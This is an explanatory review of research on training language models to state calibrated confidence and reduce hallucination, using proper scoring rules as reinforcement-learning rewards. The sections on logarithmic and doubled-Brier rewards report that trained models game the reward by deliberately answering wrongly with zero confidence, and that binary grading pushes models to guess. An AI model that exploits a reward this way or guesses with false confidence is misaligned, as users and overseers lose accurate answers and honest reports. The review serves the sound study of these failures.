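Ma and colleagues also found calibration errors above 0.3 on competition mathematics in every model they tested before GRPO. They call a model "base" if it hasn't yet had GRPO, even if its developers have already tuned it. This was true of at least two of their models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which is the released model with its thinking mode switched off. The theory gives no reason to expect tuned models to be calibrated, so the errors in these two don't contradict the finding that base models are.

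The theory's other condition probably fails too. These models work through each problem before answering, and on competition mathematics they probably can't predict their final answers from the question. But this can't fully explain why Ma and colleagues' models were overconfident, because base models were underconfident when Nakkiran and colleagues let them reason about mathematics.

The two groups also measured confidence differently. Nakkiran and colleagues counted how often sampled answers agreed. Ma and colleagues define confidence as the probability of the whole written solution, but a 500-token solution would need an average token probability of about 0.9997 to reach 0.88. Their figures are therefore probably averages per token, which mostly reflect how predictable the wording is. Before GRPO, Qwen3-8B's calibration error was only 0.075 on an easier test, where it was right 84.7% of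 the time, but 0.486 and 0.461 on two harder ones, where it was right 20.0% and 27.5% of the time. This pattern would appear if confidence hardly changed with problem difficulty.

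## Can a proper scoring rule used as a reward reduce hallucination?

Rewarding models only for correct answers encourages guessing and tends to make them overconfident. Adding a proper scoring rule to the reward can train a model to give a realistic estimate of how likely each answer is to be correct, often with little loss of accuracy. But the model still gets about as many answers wrong, so hallucination falls only if the model, or the software around it, withholds low-confidence answers.

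### Why guessing pays

In this section, p is the chance that a model's answer is right and q is the confidence the model states. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Answering then scores p on average, so even guessing a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than saying "I don't know". Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing is still the best policy whenever the search fails.

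Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. Developers who want high scores on these benchmarks therefore have a reason to train models that guess.

Their remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. For a threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering is then worth

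p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0 it disappears, which brings back ordinary grading.

Some school and university entrance exams have long had penalties like this. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt them too, because a few separate hallucination tests would do little to offset the benchmarks that reward guessing. Stating the threshold also matters. If it is hidden, the size of the penalty determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher. If it is stated, a single model can do best at every threshold by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below it.

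### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for a number as well as an answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model reason, answer, and then state its confidence. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

a − (q − a)²,

which is correctness minus a Brier penalty on the stated confidence. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², so the average reward is

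p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the expected reward for any answer is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right. That maximum is p², which rises with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. The next table shows the rewards for an answer that is right 60% of the time.

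| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

Small errors in confidence cost very little. Stating 50% instead of 60% lowers the average reward by only 0.01.

### When a deliberately wrong answer pays more

The logarithmic score is also proper, but combining it with a reward for correctness can favor deliberate errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 + log q and a wrong one earns log(1 − q), where q is the model's stated confidence. With an honest confidence of 60%, the answer in the table earns 0.49 when right and −0.92 when wrong, for an average of −0.07. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and states zero confidence always earns 0. The deliberate error therefore has a higher expected reward than any honest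 answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

A larger bonus for correctness reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With a bonus of 10, the deliberate error gives a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is below about one in 8,000.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards favour both accuracy and honesty. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer and g(q) the reward for a wrong one, where f never falls and g never rises as q grows. If honesty is optimal, then p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0. An honest answer is worth

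W(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p),

and differentiating this and removing the terms that sum to zero leaves W′(p) = f(p) − g(p). A likelier answer is therefore never worth less, provided that being right pays at least as much as being wrong at every level of confidence. The gap between f and g is smallest at zero confidence, so that is the only place one needs to check.

RLCR passes because f and g, the rewards for a correct and a wrong answer, are both 0 at q = 0. The logarithmic reward fails because f falls without limit as q approaches 0. A bounded reward can also fail. If we double RLCR's Brier penalty, f(0) is −1 and g(0) is 0, so a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns more on average than the model's best answer whenever that answer is less than 50% likely to be right.

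Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with each of these rewards. The questions came from HotpotQA and require combining information from short texts supplied with them. In this version, some of the texts were missing. The table shows accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
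| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The last two rewards caused the largest relative drop in accuracy on the hard questions, where the chance of being right is lowest. Some of the model's answers were just "Unknown" with zero confidence. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy under both rewards fell almost to zero. But training doesn't always lead a model to exploit the incentive to make deliberate errors. Accuracy barely changed on the original HotpotQA questions, and Damani and colleagues also saw no deliberate errors when they trained on HotpotQA with the logarithmic reward. In a simple guessing game, however, the same reward led the model to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time.

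Using only a calibration score as the reward works even worse, because a wrong answer given with zero confidence gets a perfect score. Accuracy fell to about zero in both groups' experiments.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee good training either. One of the rewards that passes lowered accuracy on easy problems in that mathematics set from 53% to 33%. The rewards that pass all have the same optimum, but some penalise overconfidence more and others penalise underconfidence more. In most of the experiments, the trained models tended towards whichever was penalised less.

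### Does honest confidence carry over to new tasks?

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, many with texts missing, then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. The third row of the table adds a second model trained only to estimate whether the first model's answers are right.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
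|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, separate estimator | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other datasets, it halved the error to 0.21, which is still large. On some of these datasets, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers also added up to more than 100%.

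RLCR also improved discrimination, which matters more than calibration for choosing which answers to withhold. On HotpotQA, discrimination was 0.69 with RLCR and 0.50 with the correctness reward, which is no better than chance.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number lowered its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was only 0.09 even when it skipped that analysis.

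*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports similar gains in calibration, but sometimes a larger drop in accuracy, for models trained on mathematics. For Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the correctness reward with RLCR lowered calibration error on mathematics from 0.40 to 0.22 and accuracy from 56.9% to 54.8%. On six other kinds of test, calibration error fell from 0.50 to 0.20 and accuracy from 47.6% to 46.0%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on mathematics fell from 59.5% to 52.1%. The exact optimum of the reward involves no such loss, so the loss must arise because training falls short of that optimum. Lee and Lee recovered more than half of the lost accuracy by also having the model rate its confidence in its reasoning.

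### Averaging over every threshold

Kalai and colleagues' penalty can also be used directly as a reward. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried this by putting a random threshold in each training question. But the threshold had little effect on the model's behavior, and the model abstained too often even when errors carried no penalty.

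They then had the model state its confidence and averaged the reward over all thresholds. To keep the reward bounded, they gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which leaves the break-even point at p = t. A model that states q counts as answering at every threshold up to q and abstaining at every higher one. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average reward is

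q(2a − 1) + ∫ (2t − 1) dt, over t from q to 1, = 2aq − q².

This equals a − (q − a)², the RLCR reward. A model trained with RLCR therefore learns to do well across the whole range of error penalties, and a user can choose the threshold after training.

Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics in this way and tested it on 100 very hard competition problems. Accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 36.1% after training on correctness alone, and calibration error fell from 0.56 to 0.18. With a cutoff at 50% confidence, the model gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one 78% of the time, up from 39%.

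SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions unlike anything in the training data, was the harder test. The model could answer only about 6% of them correctly, both before and after training. But with the 50% cutoff, it would have made the right decision about whether to answer on 54% of questions, up from 14%. Almost all the remaining errors would have been false answers, since the model had so few correct answers to withhold. It would have answered falsely on 40–46% of questions, compared with at least 80% before training. Training therefore greatly reduced hallucination without teaching the model any new facts.

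The experiments used PPO, a standard algorithm that already trains a second network with a squared-error loss to predict the final reward. Using that prediction as the confidence gave the lowest calibration error on the competition problems, 0.06, but on SimpleQA the error was 0.67, compared with 0.46 for the stated confidence.

### The distribution over text can still collapse

In these methods, the proper score applies to a number the model writes or to its choice to abstain, whereas in pretraining it applies to the model's distribution over text. RLCR can therefore calibrate the model's stated confidence while the probabilities it assigns to its answers move close to 0 or 1.

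In the previous section's yes-or-no questions, the model's favourite answer is right 70% of the time. If the model states each answer's actual chance of being right, RLCR's average reward is 0.49 for the favourite answer and 0.09 for the other. The best policy is therefore to give the favourite every time and state 70% confidence. The stated confidence then has no calibration error, but the model gives the favourite answer with probability 100%, so confidence measured from token probabilities is 30 points too high. Repeated sampling would give the same answer each time, just as under a reward for correctness alone.

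### Rewarding a list of answers

To get more varied answers, *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to list K different answers in a single response and rewards it for the number that are correct. If a question has only one right answer, the expected reward is the chance that the list contains it, which is similar to pass@k. A second version also asks for a confidence in each answer and subtracts the average Brier penalty from the reward. For example, for a patient with a fever who was coughing up blood, a model trained this way suggested tuberculosis at 40%, and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each.

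The experiment compared Qwen3-8B trained to list three answers with models trained to give one. The table shows results for the version without confidences. "One answer, sampled three times" combines three separate responses. In the second row, the same model was simply prompted for a list.

| Training and output | Correct diagnoses per set | First diagnosis correct | Correct programs per set | Different programs per set | First program correct |
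|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, sampled three times | 0.62 | 50% | 0.98 | 2.09 | 29% |
| One answer, prompted for a list | 0.67 | 42% | 0.95 | 1.93 | 35% |
| List of answers | 0.79 | 42% | 1.35 | 2.98 | 49% |

In programming, training on lists improved both variety and accuracy. In diagnosis, the lists included more of the correct conditions after training, but the first condition listed was right less often than a single answer. Prompting alone already made nearly all the listed diagnoses different, so the training helped mainly by making more of them correct.

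The training also rewards the model for making the answers within a list different, which partly explains their variety. Two responses to the same question may still be identical, because the optimum is a list of the K answers most likely to be right, and a model could produce that list every time. Such a list is enough for a doctor who wants to see the alternatives, but the training wouldn't by itself make a model's stories more varied.

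### How often current models guess

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a factual test that penalises wrong answers. Its reasoning was much the same as Kalai and colleagues'. The firm's overall ranking now also gives some credit for abstaining. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the weights as 10% of the overall score for accuracy on this test and 5% for avoiding guesses. With these weights, a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly, gets a tenth of the rest wrong and abstains on the others would gain from another guess only if its chance of being right were above about 59%.

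Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it can't answer correctly. When the test launched, the firm reported that all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. On a later leaderboard, it put the three lowest hallucination rates at 1%, 12% and 13%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were on that leaderboard but not among those three, so their rates were at least 13%.

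A low rate doesn't mean a model knows more. MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, had the 1% rate, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. Rates also depend on the test. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra was 4.2% in its launch post and 2% after a correction, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026).

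A low hallucination rate doesn't show which rewards a model was trained with. It could come from a proper score, a fixed penalty for errors, or examples of when to say "I don't know", and models also differ in their data and size. Developers usually publish little about their rewards. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that, for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, the company disclosed few details beyond the general kinds of data and the use of reinforcement learning. The rate can change quickly between versions. It fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. A change that large suggests that developers have considerable control over how often a model guesses, but it doesn't show which part of the training caused the change.
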